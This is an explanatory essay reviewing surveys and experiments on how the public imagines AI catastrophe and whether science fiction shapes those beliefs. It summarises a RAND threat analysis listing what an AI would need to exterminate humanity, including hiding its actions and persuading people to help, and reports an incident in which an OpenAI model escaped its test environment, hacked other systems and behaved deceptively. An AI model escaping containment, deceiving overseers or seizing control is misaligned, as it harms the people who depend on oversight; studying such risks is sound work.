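Most people don't mention AI when researchers ask them what might wipe out humanity. In *British public perception of existential risks*, Elsey and Moss (2024) asked 1,452 British adults to list the three things they thought most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. A language model sorted the answers into categories, and the researchers checked the results by hand. After weighting the answers to match the population, they estimated that 9% of British adults would name AI or robots.

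In 2023 YouGov asked the British public a similar question, but let people pick up to three causes from a list.

| Cause of extinction | Named it without a list, 2024 | Picked it from a list, 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Climate change | 58% | 38% |
| Nuclear war or other weapons of mass destruction | 42% | 55% |
| Pandemics | 37% | 29% |
| Asteroids and other dangers from space | 25% | 20% |
| AI or robots | 9% | 17% |

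The share of people who named AI was nearly twice as high when they chose from a list, even though they seem to have picked only about two causes each, while about nine in ten people in the open survey gave three. Most other causes were named more often without a list. Nuclear weapons were named less often, but many people in the open survey simply wrote "war", and 75% named war or weapons of mass destruction in some form.

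Elsey and Moss suggest two explanations. People may not think of the idea until they see it on a list, and then find it plausible. Or they may have already thought of it but left it out for fear of looking silly.

A Rethink Priorities poll of 2,444 Americans in April 2023 gives some evidence about whether embarrassment keeps people from saying they expect AI to cause extinction. An estimated 9% of American adults thought that extinction from AI within ten years was at least moderately likely. When participants guessed how many of their fellow Americans thought so, the average guess was 18% and the median was 13%. People who hide an embarrassing belief can still safely attribute it to others, so if many were hiding this one, the guesses should have been much higher than 9%. They were only somewhat higher, which could also mean that people are bad at guessing. It seems more likely that the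 idea mostly doesn't occur to people.

A list doesn't always produce a high number, either. When the same poll had people choose only one cause from a list, 4% chose AI. All these questions measure how AI ranks against other dangers, so the 9% leaves out anyone who thinks AI is quite likely to end humanity but considers three other causes likelier.

### More people now think of AI

The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation concerned with public awareness of the risk, has asked Americans nearly the same open question four times. It counts answers of "robots" and "computers" as AI, but not "technology". The share who named AI rose from 7% in December 2022 to 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in the latest survey.

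With a sample of 300, the last two figures each have a margin of error of four or five points, so the rise between them is probably real. The 24% is less reliable as an estimate for the whole country because the participants came from Prolific, whose users know more about AI than the general public does. The organisation also calls its method rough because some people give careless or contradictory answers.

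The rise may also differ by political ideology. In YouGov polls that asked directly about concern that AI will end humanity, the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives hardly changed, from 45% to 44% (*Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*).

AI researchers' answers also depend on the question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* cites a 2023 survey in which 1,321 of them estimated the probability that AI will cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%. But *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, reports that when a team asked more than 4,000 researchers what worries them most about AI, existential threats did not dominate the answers.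 The two results are compatible, because someone can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about a smaller harm they consider almost certain.

### Asking for more than a word

Survey respondents who write only "AI" in an answer box don't explain how it would kill people. No published survey seems to have asked a large sample of the public to explain this step by step, but two studies from spring 2026 recorded people talking about AI at some length.

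For Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, In Their Own Words* (2026), 1,087 American adults spoke their answers into a microphone. YouGov used an AI interviewer to question 1,263 people in the UK and 1,184 in the US. The interviewer asked each person up to 12 questions, beginning with what they would say to the leaders of the world's biggest AI companies.

In the UK, 32% of YouGov's interviewees talked about misuse, 31% about jobs, 27% about education and skills, and 26% about safety and catastrophic risk. In the US, YouGov found that 29% talked about work and 20% about long-term existential risk. People evidently talk about catastrophe quite often when they discuss AI, though in both countries everyday usefulness came up more than twice as often as catastrophe did.

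These shares are a rough guide to what people imagine. The interviewees had agreed to chat with an AI and don't represent either country. The catastrophe themes also grouped loss of control with weapons, so they may include people who never pictured an AI acting against anyone's wishes. Many of those who talked about misuse or jobs were not describing a catastrophe. The quotations are more useful because they show which steps people imagine leading to a catastrophe.

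### Robots, armies and stolen weapons

A woman in Florida told Slingshot Strategies that she was totally against using AI in war because in Hollywood films "it never ends well". A man in north-west England told YouGov that he foresaw "greed, war, market corruption and collapse in society", and pointed out that robots and AI already help governments fight wars.

In this picture, the AI's power is easy to explain, because armies buy the weapons and connect the AI to them. People are vaguer about its aim. They may expect it to do what a bad government wants, or to turn on people, perhaps after becoming conscious, but they don't say why it would turn on them.

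Some people described AI causing harm by mistake, without any hostile aim. Slingshot Strategies told respondents that the US military had used AI to identify more than 2,000 targets in Iran, and asked how they felt about this. More supported it than opposed it, but several objectors cited the bombing of a girls' school as evidence that such targeting was already going wrong. These objectors gave a plausible cause (a mistake) and a real harm, but to explain a global catastrophe they would also have to say how one mistake could lead to another. For example, two countries' automated defences might each respond to the other's faster than any officer could intervene.

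An AI that seizes weapons nobody gave it needs a longer explanation. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, describes one attempt in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team assumed that an AI was trying to exterminate humanity and asked whether it could succeed. They concluded that it would need four things:

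1. An objective of causing extinction.
2. Control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as missile launchers or chemical plants.
3. The ability to persuade people to help it and to hide what it is doing.
4. The ability to keep going after the people who maintain it have died.

None of the quotations YouGov published with its interviews covers the last two. People tend to imagine the start of the war without considering who would repair the power stations during it.

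The RAND team also found that some people would probably survive even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. The team thought that a combination of pathogens could come close to killing everyone if the AI could also reach the communities that isolated themselves. Another possible route to extinction was secretly making a few hundred million tonnes of greenhouse gases far more potent than carbon dioxide. Lay people who picture missiles may therefore be imagining a cataclysm that falls short of extinction.

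### In the wrong hands

In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, 52% of Americans said they worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% worried more about autonomous AI agents harming it. According to Semafor's *Americans widely expect AI-fueled attacks, poll finds* (2025), nearly nine in ten American adults think foreign governments are at least somewhat likely to use AI to attack the US within 20 years.

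People can describe every step of a small crime that uses AI. One man in south-east England told YouGov that someone could copy a child's voice to raise a false alarm with a parent. The criminal has the aim and uses software to produce the voice, and the parent has no time to check whether the alarm is real.

When people describe how AI could enable larger crimes, they leave out steps. A man in Ohio told Slingshot Strategies that AI could be very dangerous "in the wrong hands", which attributes the harmful aim to people but doesn't explain how AI would help them achieve it. Someone who wants to start an epidemic needs a pathogen and laboratory skills, and has to get past both the chatbot's filters and the police. AI might help with some of these steps more than others. A closed survey question can hide the gap by supplying the missing step. Demand Progress' *AI Safety Toplines* (2025) asked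 adults whether AI could be used dangerously in the next few years, giving weapons of mass destruction and blackmail as examples, and 63% said yes.

People who worry about AI being in the wrong hands often have a company in mind. A man in Scotland told YouGov that he considered AI as destructive as nuclear weapons, which no one would allow a private company to own. An American woman told YouGov that AI was already starting to write its own code, and that she didn't want Elon Musk or OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to determine how her government acted. Her remark about code is part of the argument that AI could rapidly improve itself, but she expected the resulting power to go to the owners rather than to the AI.

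One New Jersey woman told Slingshot Strategies that companies might cut corners on safety for the sake of profit. Her account explains why a company might release a system it hasn't tested properly, even if nobody intends harm, and it would fit misalignment as well as misuse. But YouGov's opening question was about company leaders, and Slingshot asked about particular companies, so both studies probably made people think of corporate behaviour more than they otherwise would have.

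### Forgetting how to manage without it

A woman in Wales told YouGov that people should learn to form their own thoughts and that "AI makes us passive". Of the British interviewees, 27% raised education and skills, but some of them had hopes for AI tutoring, so fewer than 27% feared a loss of ability.

People seem readier to believe that AI weakens other people's thinking than their own. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious tested warnings about AI on groups of liberals and conservatives. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the claim that AI is making people dumber drew a weak response because participants who used AI didn't think it was making them dumber, though they did worry about children.

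Dependence on AI can become dangerous even if the AI has no goals of its own. People hand over one task at a time, usually for good reasons, and the system's power grows with each one. The people quoted don't say why humans couldn't take the tasks back. The supermarket chain couldn't easily do so once it had dismissed the staff who ordered stock by hand. For this to cause a catastrophe, it would have to happen across a whole country's hospitals, banks and power companies.

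Some experts would find this view familiar. One expert in Severin Field's survey thought it was a mistake to expect catastrophe from rogue AI rather than from harms to society that build up slowly.

### After the jobs go

Slingshot Strategies told respondents about an AI executive's warning that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear and unemployment could reach 10% to 20% within five years. In response, 48% expressed fear or firm opposition to replacing workers with AI, though they had not raised the subject themselves.

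A 79-year-old woman in Michigan said mass unemployment would make the whole economy collapse: "I don't think that robots buy consumer goods." A man in Scotland told YouGov that governments would need something like a universal basic income to prevent the hoarding of wealth and "mass civil unrest".

Explanations that involve job loss are some of the most complete that anyone gave. In them, employers replace workers with AI to save money, and the dismissed workers stop spending, which hurts other businesses. Each step follows from the one before, and none requires the AI to disobey.

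The woman in Michigan left out the government's response, which the man in Scotland included. Suppose 20% of workers lose their jobs, and government benefits replace 60% of their wages. If the other workers keep their pay and the government funds the benefits by taxing the companies' new profits, workers' total income falls by 8% rather than 20%. That could still mean a terrible recession, but whether it becomes a collapse depends on choices people make afterwards. The downturn would have to get far worse to threaten human survival.

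### Rating 71 possible futures

For *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Philipp Brauner and colleagues at RWTH Aachen University asked 1,100 people in Germany and 119 academics with some expertise in AI to rate statements about what AI will do or be in ten years. Most of the academics also lived in Germany. Each person rated a random 15 of the 71 statements on six-point scales, including how likely the development was and how much risk it posed to them personally. The results range from -100, if everyone chose the lowest point on a scale, to +100, if everyone chose the highest.

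| In ten years... | Likelihood, public | Likelihood, academics | Personal risk, public | Personal risk, academics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI destroys humanity | -20 | -76 | +42 | +31 |
| Humans can no longer control AI | +18 | -24 | +57 | +44 |
| AI considers humans a threat | -12 | -47 | +39 | +23 |
| AI determines warfare | +24 | +40 | +66 | +72 |
| Criminals misuse AI | +68 | +91 | +68 | +78 |
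| AI destroys many jobs | +46 | +57 | +49 | +46 |
| AI makes society lazy | +27 | -4 | +38 | +10 |

Across the 71 statements overall, the academics thought the developments were more likely than the public did. But they considered losing control of AI and the destruction of humanity much less likely than the public did. Both groups thought criminal misuse was very likely, and the public rated it the greatest personal risk on the list.

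On average, the public leaned towards expecting AI to escape human control, but against expecting it to consider humans a threat or destroy humanity. These views are consistent, since people could lose control of an AI that doesn't consider them a threat, and could survive losing control. But the averages can't show that any one person held all three views. Each participant saw only 15 statements, so about 46 of the 1,100 would have rated both the loss of control and the destruction of humanity.

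For the same reason, each statement received only about 25 ratings from academics. If these varied as much as the academics' ratings did overall, an average could easily be off by 25 points. The gaps of 56 and 42 points in the first two rows are too large to be due to chance, but chance could explain the 11-point gap over jobs.

Some of the ratings make little sense if taken literally. The public saw less personal risk in AI destroying humanity than in criminals misusing it, even though the destruction of humanity would presumably kill them too. Respondents may have rated that risk lower because they considered it unlikely. They also answered quickly, taking a median of 9.8 minutes for a survey that included 75 ratings, or less than eight seconds per rating. Brauner and colleagues acknowledge that their method captures emotional reactions more than careful thought.

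Not all experts share the academics' view of human control over AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* reports that its respondents were very confident that AI will operate outside human control within ten years, which puts them closer to the German public than to the academics. Over half put the risk of a resulting catastrophe at or above the level they considered acceptable.

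### Why extinction may be hard to take in

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, propose that ordinary features of psychology make people resist warnings about extinction. They work for the Seismic Foundation, the communications agency Blue State and the policy organisation Centre for Future Generations. They want to mobilise the public behind regulation, so they focus mainly on what moves people to act rather than on what people understand.

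They draw partly on terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people defend their existing beliefs and avoid the subject. They also cite exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate how much something will grow if it keeps multiplying. Something that doubles every year will be 1,024 times as large after ten years, but a person who adds the first year's increase each year will expect it to be 11 times as large. This bias might be one reason people dismissed AI as not yet a threat. Finally, nobody has lived through an AI takeover, and people engage more easily with information that relates to their own lives.

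The British survey raises a problem for this account. Nuclear war should remind people of death as much as AI does, yet 42% named it or similar weapons without prompting. Trippenbach and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that nuclear weapons destroyed two cities, and that millions of people once had personal memories of bombing. But a quarter of the British sample named asteroids or other dangers from space, which no living person has seen devastate a city. Anyone can picture a large rock hitting the Earth. People may find AI harder to think of because they can't picture what it would do, even if they are willing to think about death.

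In October 2025 the researchers showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages, drawn from a pool of 18, and asked them to choose the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst. The results don't show whether the existential risk messages did worst because people avoided the thought of death, misjudged a growth rate or simply found the other messages more urgent.

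Asking people to rate reasons not to develop advanced AI gives nearly the opposite result. When the Future of Life Institute asked Americans to do this, they gave the highest ratings to the reasons it labels "replacement" and "extinction". The two results are compatible, because a person can consider extinction a very strong reason not to build something and still be more likely to sign a petition about their child's school.

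The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% said that AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. The barriers that Trippenbach and colleagues describe may do more to explain the 6% than the 27%.

A real example may make the danger easier to picture. In its first round of groups, Engagious quoted warnings from the heads of AI companies, which did not convince conservatives. In the second, it described an incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others, including the AI company Hugging Face, and behaved deceptively. Participants then found future catastrophes much more plausible, and some mentioned films with similar plots. Engagious also changed other parts of its script between the rounds, so the incident may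 not fully explain the difference. Unlike most of the catastrophes people imagine, the incident involved an AI doing something nobody had asked it to do.

### How the lay routes compare with the experts'

Experts often sort the possible causes of an AI catastrophe into malicious use, an AI race, organisational risks and rogue AI, the four categories in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). In an AI race, competition pushes armies or companies to use unsafe systems or hand control to them. Organisational risks include accidents at developers with a poor safety culture, leaks, and companies suppressing their staff's concerns.

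| What people imagine | Where the aim comes from | Where the power comes from | What they tend to skip | Closest expert category |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| War with robots | A government, or unexplained hostility | Armies hand over weapons | How one clash or mistake spreads | AI race |
| An AI seizes weapons | Unexplained | Unexplained | How it gets access, help and secrecy | Rogue AI |
| The wrong hands | A criminal, government or company | The AI's abilities | Materials, safeguards and defenders | Malicious use |
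| Dependence | No harmful aim required | People hand over tasks | Why they can't take them back | AI race |
| Collapse after job losses | Employers want to cut costs | Employers hand over work | How governments respond | AI race |

The third column from the right doesn't distinguish between power that a system takes and power that people give it. In most of these routes people give the system its power, and AI systems would probably get much of their power this way in reality too. An AI agent doesn't have to steal a password if its owner has already entered it. Lay people who worry that armies and employers will give AI too much access therefore have a sensible concern, even if they have never heard of misalignment.

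Their accounts of misuse are also well founded, and the New Jersey woman's fear of companies cutting corners is close to what experts mean by organisational risks. Their accounts of rogue AI are the weakest, because none of the quotations YouGov published traces a harmful aim to the way developers train a system. That may be only because the interviewer didn't ask everyone something like "What would make the robots start it?"

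Specialists also skip steps. The RAND team deliberately left aside why an AI would try to exterminate anyone. Its first requirement, that the AI have an objective of causing extinction, may be too strict, because an indifferent system like the agent at the reservoir could do the same harm while pursuing something else. Some experts also use "doom" to mean the collapse of civilisation or humanity losing control over society, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). By that definition, the woman in Michigan who expects the economy to collapse because robots don't go shopping may also be describing doom.

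## Whether watching science fiction changes beliefs about AI

The woman in Florida who opposed military AI because in Hollywood films "it never ends well" knew that films had shaped her view of AI. Many commentators suspect that films have shaped other people's views too, whether or not they realise it. They usually name *The Terminator* (1984), in which a military computer system called Skynet turns on humanity and uses humanlike robots to hunt the survivors. *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence* (Bode, Huelss and colleagues, 2024) quotes an earlier report that credits the series with shaping "the public perception of AI since 1984".

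Some people who find warnings about AI exaggerated, including a few who rejected the CAIS statement, also blame films for the fear of AI. A fear that comes from a film may still be correct, since a screenwriter can be right by luck. But if films are the source, that would help explain why some people expect a dangerous AI to be conscious or hostile.

The best test would be to randomly assign people to watch *The Terminator* or something else, then compare the two groups' beliefs about AI several weeks later. This test wouldn't work on most adults now, because they have already seen killer robots on screen. Researchers have therefore used weaker methods, such as reminding people of famous films, showing them an obscure one, or comparing people who watch a lot of science fiction with people who watch little.

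### Killer robots and pictures of Skynet

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each one. Campaigners who want to ban such weapons call them "killer robots", and opponents of a ban accuse the campaigners of using film imagery to frighten the public. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tested this accusation in an experiment they describe on Good Authority, a political science website.

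Researchers asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which of a list of hit films and series they had seen, including several with killer robots. Half answered this before the questions about autonomous weapons, so that the films would be fresh in their minds, and half answered it afterwards. The researchers also varied whether the questions used the term "autonomous weapons" or "killer robots".

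Neither the label nor the reminder had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. In an earlier analysis of the label, which Carpenter reported on the world politics blog Duck of Minerva, any difference was within the margin of error. With 500 people reading each version, that margin is roughly six percentage points, so the label could have swayed a few people, but it can't explain why nearly 40% of Americans strongly opposed the weapons.

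People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed than others, and even more so if they had just answered questions about films. Because the researchers randomly chose who got this reminder, the result is some evidence that thinking about films increased fans' opposition. But the effect appeared only among the most devoted fans, and results from a small part of a sample are more likely to be flukes. The experiment also can't explain why fans were more opposed to begin with, because the researchers didn't randomly assign people to watch science fiction.

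The reminder didn't affect everyone else, perhaps because films have little influence on what most people think of these weapons, or perhaps because most people already think of the Terminator whenever someone mentions an armed robot. Young and Carpenter favor the first explanation because few people mentioned science fiction when asked to explain their views. Most gave moral or tactical reasons. That is reasonable evidence, although people can forget where they picked up an idea.

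Opinions about autonomous weapons can change with the wording of a question. In *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), the political scientist Michael Horowitz reports that support rises when a survey presents the weapons as more necessary. People seem to respond more to a reason for having a weapon than to an ominous name for it.

Pictures from films also had little effect by themselves. Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, gave 1,936 American adults a definition of AI, which came with one of four sets of pictures:

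- the Skynet logo, a Terminator and Ultron, a hostile AI from an *Avengers* film
- an Amazon smart speaker and the logo of Apple's assistant Siri
- two real personal robots
- no pictures

Some people also read that AI could solve many of the world's problems, some read that it "could spell the end of humanity", some read both claims, and some read neither. Everyone then answered questions about developing, funding and banning AI, and the researchers combined the answers into a score from 0 (strong opposition) to 4 (strong support).

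The pictures made no clear difference on average, but their effect depended on the text. Support was lowest (2.22) among people who saw Skynet and read about the end of humanity, and highest (2.70) among those who saw Siri and read about solving problems. That gap overstates the usual effect because it compares the two most extreme of 16 groups, each with about 120 people. The combination of text and picture accounted for about 1% of the variation in support.

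Bingaman and colleagues suggest that the text may have helped people interpret the pictures. A picture of a Terminator could be hard to interpret without text, since the Terminator in the second film protects people.

### Watching a whole film

Looking at a logo for a few seconds is a poor substitute for watching a full story. In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues showed 56 students a complete film. They randomly assigned 29 to watch *Robot and Frank*, in which an ageing jewel thief with mild dementia befriends the robot that looks after him. The other 27 watched *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a film unrelated to robots, about journalists who interview the inventor of a time machine. The researchers excluded anyone who had already seen or heard of either film.

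Afterwards, the students rated their agreement with several statements on five-point scales. The statements were about whether they had a clear idea of what a humanlike robot could do for old people, whether such robots fitted their principles, and whether they would use one.

Students who had watched the robot film rated their idea of such robots a full point clearer than the others did. The difference was almost as large (0.97) when they answered again about 16 days later. But their willingness to use a robot was only 0.16 points higher at first (with a margin of error of about half a point) and 0.12 points higher after the delay. The study was too small to show whether the film made people keener on robots, less keen or neither.

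The researchers did find an indirect effect on willingness, which they calculated by multiplying three links:

```
Film -> clearer idea of the robots             1.00
Clearer idea -> robots fit my principles       0.38
Robots fit my principles -> would use one      0.79

1.00 x 0.38 x 0.79 = 0.30
```

The film made the students' idea of the robots one point clearer. Each extra point of clarity went with a fit 0.38 points better, and each extra point of fit went with 0.79 points more willingness. Multiplying these figures gives a rise in willingness of about 0.30 points through clarity and fit (0.32 after two weeks). Since the film's total effect was only 0.16, its other effects must have lowered willingness by about 0.14. Appel and colleagues suggest that a clearer idea of a new technology may also put people off.

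The evidence is weaker for the indirect effect than for the effect on clarity, because only the first link comes from random assignment. The other two are correlations between the students' answers. The questions also overlap, since saying that care robots are in line with your principles is close to saying that you would use one.

The effect on clarity is more relevant to mental models. It suggests that a single film can give people a lasting sense of what a machine is like without making them like it more. Similarly, *The Terminator* might give viewers a clear idea of how an AI disaster begins without making them more afraid of one. But the students rated how clear their idea was and were not tested on its accuracy. People can feel well informed when they are not, as daily users of AI do.

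Appel and colleagues acknowledge that a frightening film might have had a different effect from this friendly one. They also cite experiments in which people used information from stories to answer questions about the real world, though less often when the story was fantastical. Fiction can also change attitudes. Jones and Paris (2018), in *It's the End of the World and They Know It*, found in three experiments that dystopian fiction increased support for radical and violent political action. A film about killer robots could plausibly change attitudes to AI too, but these experiments were about politics.

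### Years of viewing

Watching hundreds of films may change beliefs even if watching one has little effect. In the 1970s the communication researcher George Gerbner proposed cultivation theory, which holds that people who watch television for years come to believe that the real world resembles what they see on screen. For example, television drama contains far more violent crime than most neighbourhoods do, so heavy viewers should overestimate how common it is. Later researchers applied the theory to particular genres. If it holds for science fiction, someone who has seen fifty films in which machines rebel should find a real rebellion more plausible than someone who has seen one.

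To test whether watching science fiction changes beliefs about AI, researchers usually ask people how much they watch and what they believe, then look for a correlation. Young and Carpenter's result for devoted fans is a correlation of this kind, and it has at least three possible explanations. Films may have turned the fans against armed robots. People who already distrusted machines may have enjoyed films that matched their suspicions. Or something else, such as an interest in military technology, may have led people both to watch the films and to oppose the weapons.

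Researchers can rule out some of these explanations by comparing people of the same age, sex, education and so on. But they can do this only for characteristics they have measured, and they rarely measure how much people like stories about the end of the world.

Asking the same people twice helps. Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, went back in the autumn of 2020 to the people who had seen the pictures of Skynet and Siri in March, and 1,205 of them answered again. The researchers could then test whether people who watched more science fiction in March had changed their minds about AI by the autumn. Their model looks like this, with support again running from 0 to 4:

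```
Autumn support = 0.48 x March support
               + 0.02 x science fiction viewing
               + other measured influences
```

Science fiction viewing is scored from 0 (less than a few times a month) to 3 (nearly every day). The model therefore predicts that a near-daily viewer will later be 0.06 points more supportive of AI than a rare viewer who started with the same opinion. Allowing for the margin of error, the true difference is probably between 0.12 points less supportive and 0.24 points more. The other variables in the model include total television viewing, technology news, party, religious attendance, deference to scientists, age, gender, education, income and race.

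Science fiction didn't noticeably turn its regular viewers against AI during those six months. Technology news had a clearer link to opinions. People who followed it nearly every day became about 0.3 points more supportive than those who rarely did.

But six months is a short time in cultivation theory. If a film frightened someone at age 12, their answer in March already reflected that fear, so it would be part of their starting opinion in the model. Comparing the same people over time removes much of the problem of taste, along with any influence that films had years ago.

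Another possible reason for the weak result is that science fiction includes both dangerous and friendly machines. Viewers have seen Skynet and HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, but also Data, a loyal android officer in *Star Trek*, and Jarvis, the helpful AI in several Marvel films. A survey that asks only how often people watch the genre doesn't measure which kind they have seen.

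The effect of science fiction may also depend on how much people follow technology news and talk about technology. Among those who regularly followed technology news, the model predicted support of 2.89 for science fiction fans and 2.30 for people who didn't watch it. Among fans, it predicted 2.65 for those who never talked about technology with family, friends or colleagues and 1.77 for those who often did. Brewer and colleagues suggest that news coverage, which was mostly positive at the time, may have made hostile film machines seem less plausible, while people may have dwelt on those machines in conversation because they are more dramatic than helpful ones.

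That is a sensible guess, but these predictions are for people at the extremes. Adding the combinations of viewing, news and conversation to the model increased the share of variation in opinion it explained by less than one percentage point.

In March the researchers had also asked people what first came to mind when they thought about AI. About 11% mentioned science fiction, but only 35 of the 1,936 people named *The Terminator* or Skynet. Dangers such as machines taking over, surveillance or job losses were mentioned by 13%, and 1% mentioned both a danger and science fiction. People who watched more science fiction were more likely to mention a film or series, but no more likely to mention a danger.

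### The stories people know

People also encounter stories about AI outside films. In *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal surveyed 1,078 people in the UK about four hopes and four fears that recur in English-language stories about intelligent machines. They asked those who had heard of AI whether they had come across each idea in the media or in conversation, how they felt about it and whether they thought it was likely to come true.

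| AI might... | Had heard the idea | Concerned | Thought it likely |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| make us over-reliant and replace humans in jobs and relationships | 55% | 51% | 35% |
| make daily life easier | 53% | 13% | 48% |
| enable computers to become more powerful than us | 44% | 45% | 30% |
| strengthen our military with smarter weapons | 30% | 34% | 42% |
| make us prefer AI's company to people's | 20% | 51% | 18% |
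| let us live forever | 19% | 21% | 19% |
| become the perfect friend | 16% | 30% | 18% |
| make us more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 12% |

The best-known ideas are not the most worrying, which suggests that hearing a story is not enough to frighten people. The correlation between the first two columns is 0.03, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match. Only 20% were familiar with the idea that people will come to prefer AI's company, but it concerned as many people as the most familiar idea did.

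More familiar ideas did tend to seem more likely (the correlation between the first and last columns was 0.82). Hearing an idea often may make it seem more plausible, or people may talk more about things that are already happening, such as computers making daily life easier. Eight ideas are too few to settle this, and the pattern across ideas doesn't show that the people who had heard of an idea were the ones who thought it likely. The third idea in the table is also much milder than the plot of *The Terminator*, because computers could become more powerful than people without attacking anyone.

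Few survey respondents mentioned science fiction when asked how they would describe AI to a friend. Of the 622 who answered, 14 mentioned fiction, including two who named *The Terminator*, while 25% mentioned robots. Cave and colleagues attribute the mentions of robots partly to films, which usually give AI a body. These mentions may be the clearest sign of films' influence on people's mental models, though there are also many robots in factories and news reports.

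Comparing countries is another way to look for the influence of stories, since people in different countries grow up with different stories. In December 2022 and January 2023, Bode and colleagues surveyed about 500 people in each of France, India, Japan and the United States about AI in weapons. In all four countries, people most often said their thinking had been influenced by the story of AI producing smarter weapons, rather than the story of machines overthrowing their creators.

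Responses from India and Japan don't fit easily with the claim that films decide what people fear. More than a quarter of the Indian respondents named films or other popular works when asked what these stories left out, including *Enthiran* ("Robot"), whose plot involves a machine rebellion. Yet Indians were the most positive about AI. Japan is famous for friendly robots such as Astro Boy, but most Japanese respondents who explained their views were critical of AI weapons, and some objected to war altogether. Japan's postwar constitution, which renounces war, may have shaped these views more than its cartoons did. Countries differ in so many ways that a comparison of four can't isolate the effect of stories.

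The survey also asked people whether popular culture had influenced their views on regulating AI weapons. In India 57% said yes, as did 51% in the United States and 39% in France, while 51% in Japan were unsure. Many more people said yes than mention films unprompted, but half of the Indian respondents and 42% of the Americans answered "I don't know" when asked to explain. People are poor judges of what has influenced them. They can credit a film with a belief they would have held anyway, or forget that a belief came from a film.

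Bode and colleagues conclude that the Terminator image may be less influential than many people assume. Many of their respondents worried more that people would use AI for bad purposes.

### Testing beliefs about an AI catastrophe

These experiments make it unlikely that a mention of killer robots or a picture of Skynet is enough to frighten the average person. But they measured whether people approve of AI or would use a robot, so they can't show whether films change beliefs about how AI could become dangerous. A film could leave someone's support for AI research unchanged and still convince them that AI becomes dangerous when it becomes conscious.

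No published experiment seems to have measured beliefs about AI catastrophe before and after a film. Dartmouth's *AI’s Future Depends on Today’s Choices* (2026) describes a panel discussion that followed a campus screening of *The AI Doc*, a documentary in which a father-to-be explores the dangers and promise of AI. As a first step, the audience at such a screening could have filled out a short questionnaire before and after the film.

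*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* surveyed people at a Harvard talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, the median estimate afterwards was a 70% chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment. People who attend such a talk are not a representative sample of the public.

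*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) describes a design that would be better suited to testing the effect of a film. Participants answer questions about AI, read one of five packets of text, and then answer questions again. The "Doomsday" packet contains articles about severe, large-scale risks. The researchers included it to check whether a single reading session can change people's views at all.

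Researchers could replace the packets with films, assign them at random and question people again a few weeks later. They should ask how worried people are, but also what might make an AI turn against its makers and what might stop anyone from switching it off. If people who watched *The Terminator* answered more often than other participants that the machine would become conscious and hate us, the film would have changed their mental model, even if they were no more afraid than before.

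## How people use film plots when they reason about AI

People can reason with a film's plot without believing it will happen. Someone who finds *The Terminator* silly may still use it to work out what a dangerous AI would do, and a survey about viewing habits would miss this. Vicsek and Pinter (2026) looked for this kind of reasoning in *Envisioning AI futures* by asking people separately what they could imagine and what they expected.

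### What sixty students could imagine

Researchers interviewed 60 undergraduates aged 19 to 23 at universities in Budapest, excluding anyone who studied a technical subject or worked in IT. They held 30 interviews between October 2021 and April 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and another 30, with different students, between October 2024 and February 2025. Each interview lasted 30 to 60 minutes. The interviewers asked the students to imagine a very bad and a very good long-term future with AI and robots, however unlikely, and separately asked what they thought would really happen.

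Fifty of the 60 people brought up science fiction without being asked, though only 15 said they liked it. One student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Another, who didn't watch science fiction, knew about AI takeovers from other people and from jokes on the internet.

Far fewer people mentioned science fiction in the earlier surveys in the United States and the UK. Those surveys asked for a quick answer, while the students talked at length and had to describe the worst future they could think of. So people seem to think of films readily when they have to describe a disaster, even if they rarely mention them otherwise.

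Students easily imagined bad futures. One described a war between humans and robots in which "everything is in flames, and you're running away". He then described a robot dictatorship with people living in smaller civilisations, and said he had probably got this from a film whose title he didn't know. Other students described machines rising up, or people becoming useless and sitting at home all day, as in *WALL-E*.

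Most of the students' descriptions of a good future were short and vague. They hoped for better healthcare and education, or for robots that would cook, clean and wash the dishes. Only a few could think of a film that helped them imagine a good future, and some of those students used the pleasant scenes before the trouble starts. More than half said the bad future was easier to imagine. One pointed out that a world where everyone is satisfied has less potential for drama. Vicsek and Pinter call the difference an "imagination gap" and attribute it largely to the shortage of hopeful stories. That is plausible, but happiness may be harder to describe than disaster regardless of what films people have seen, and the interviews can't distinguish between the two explanations.

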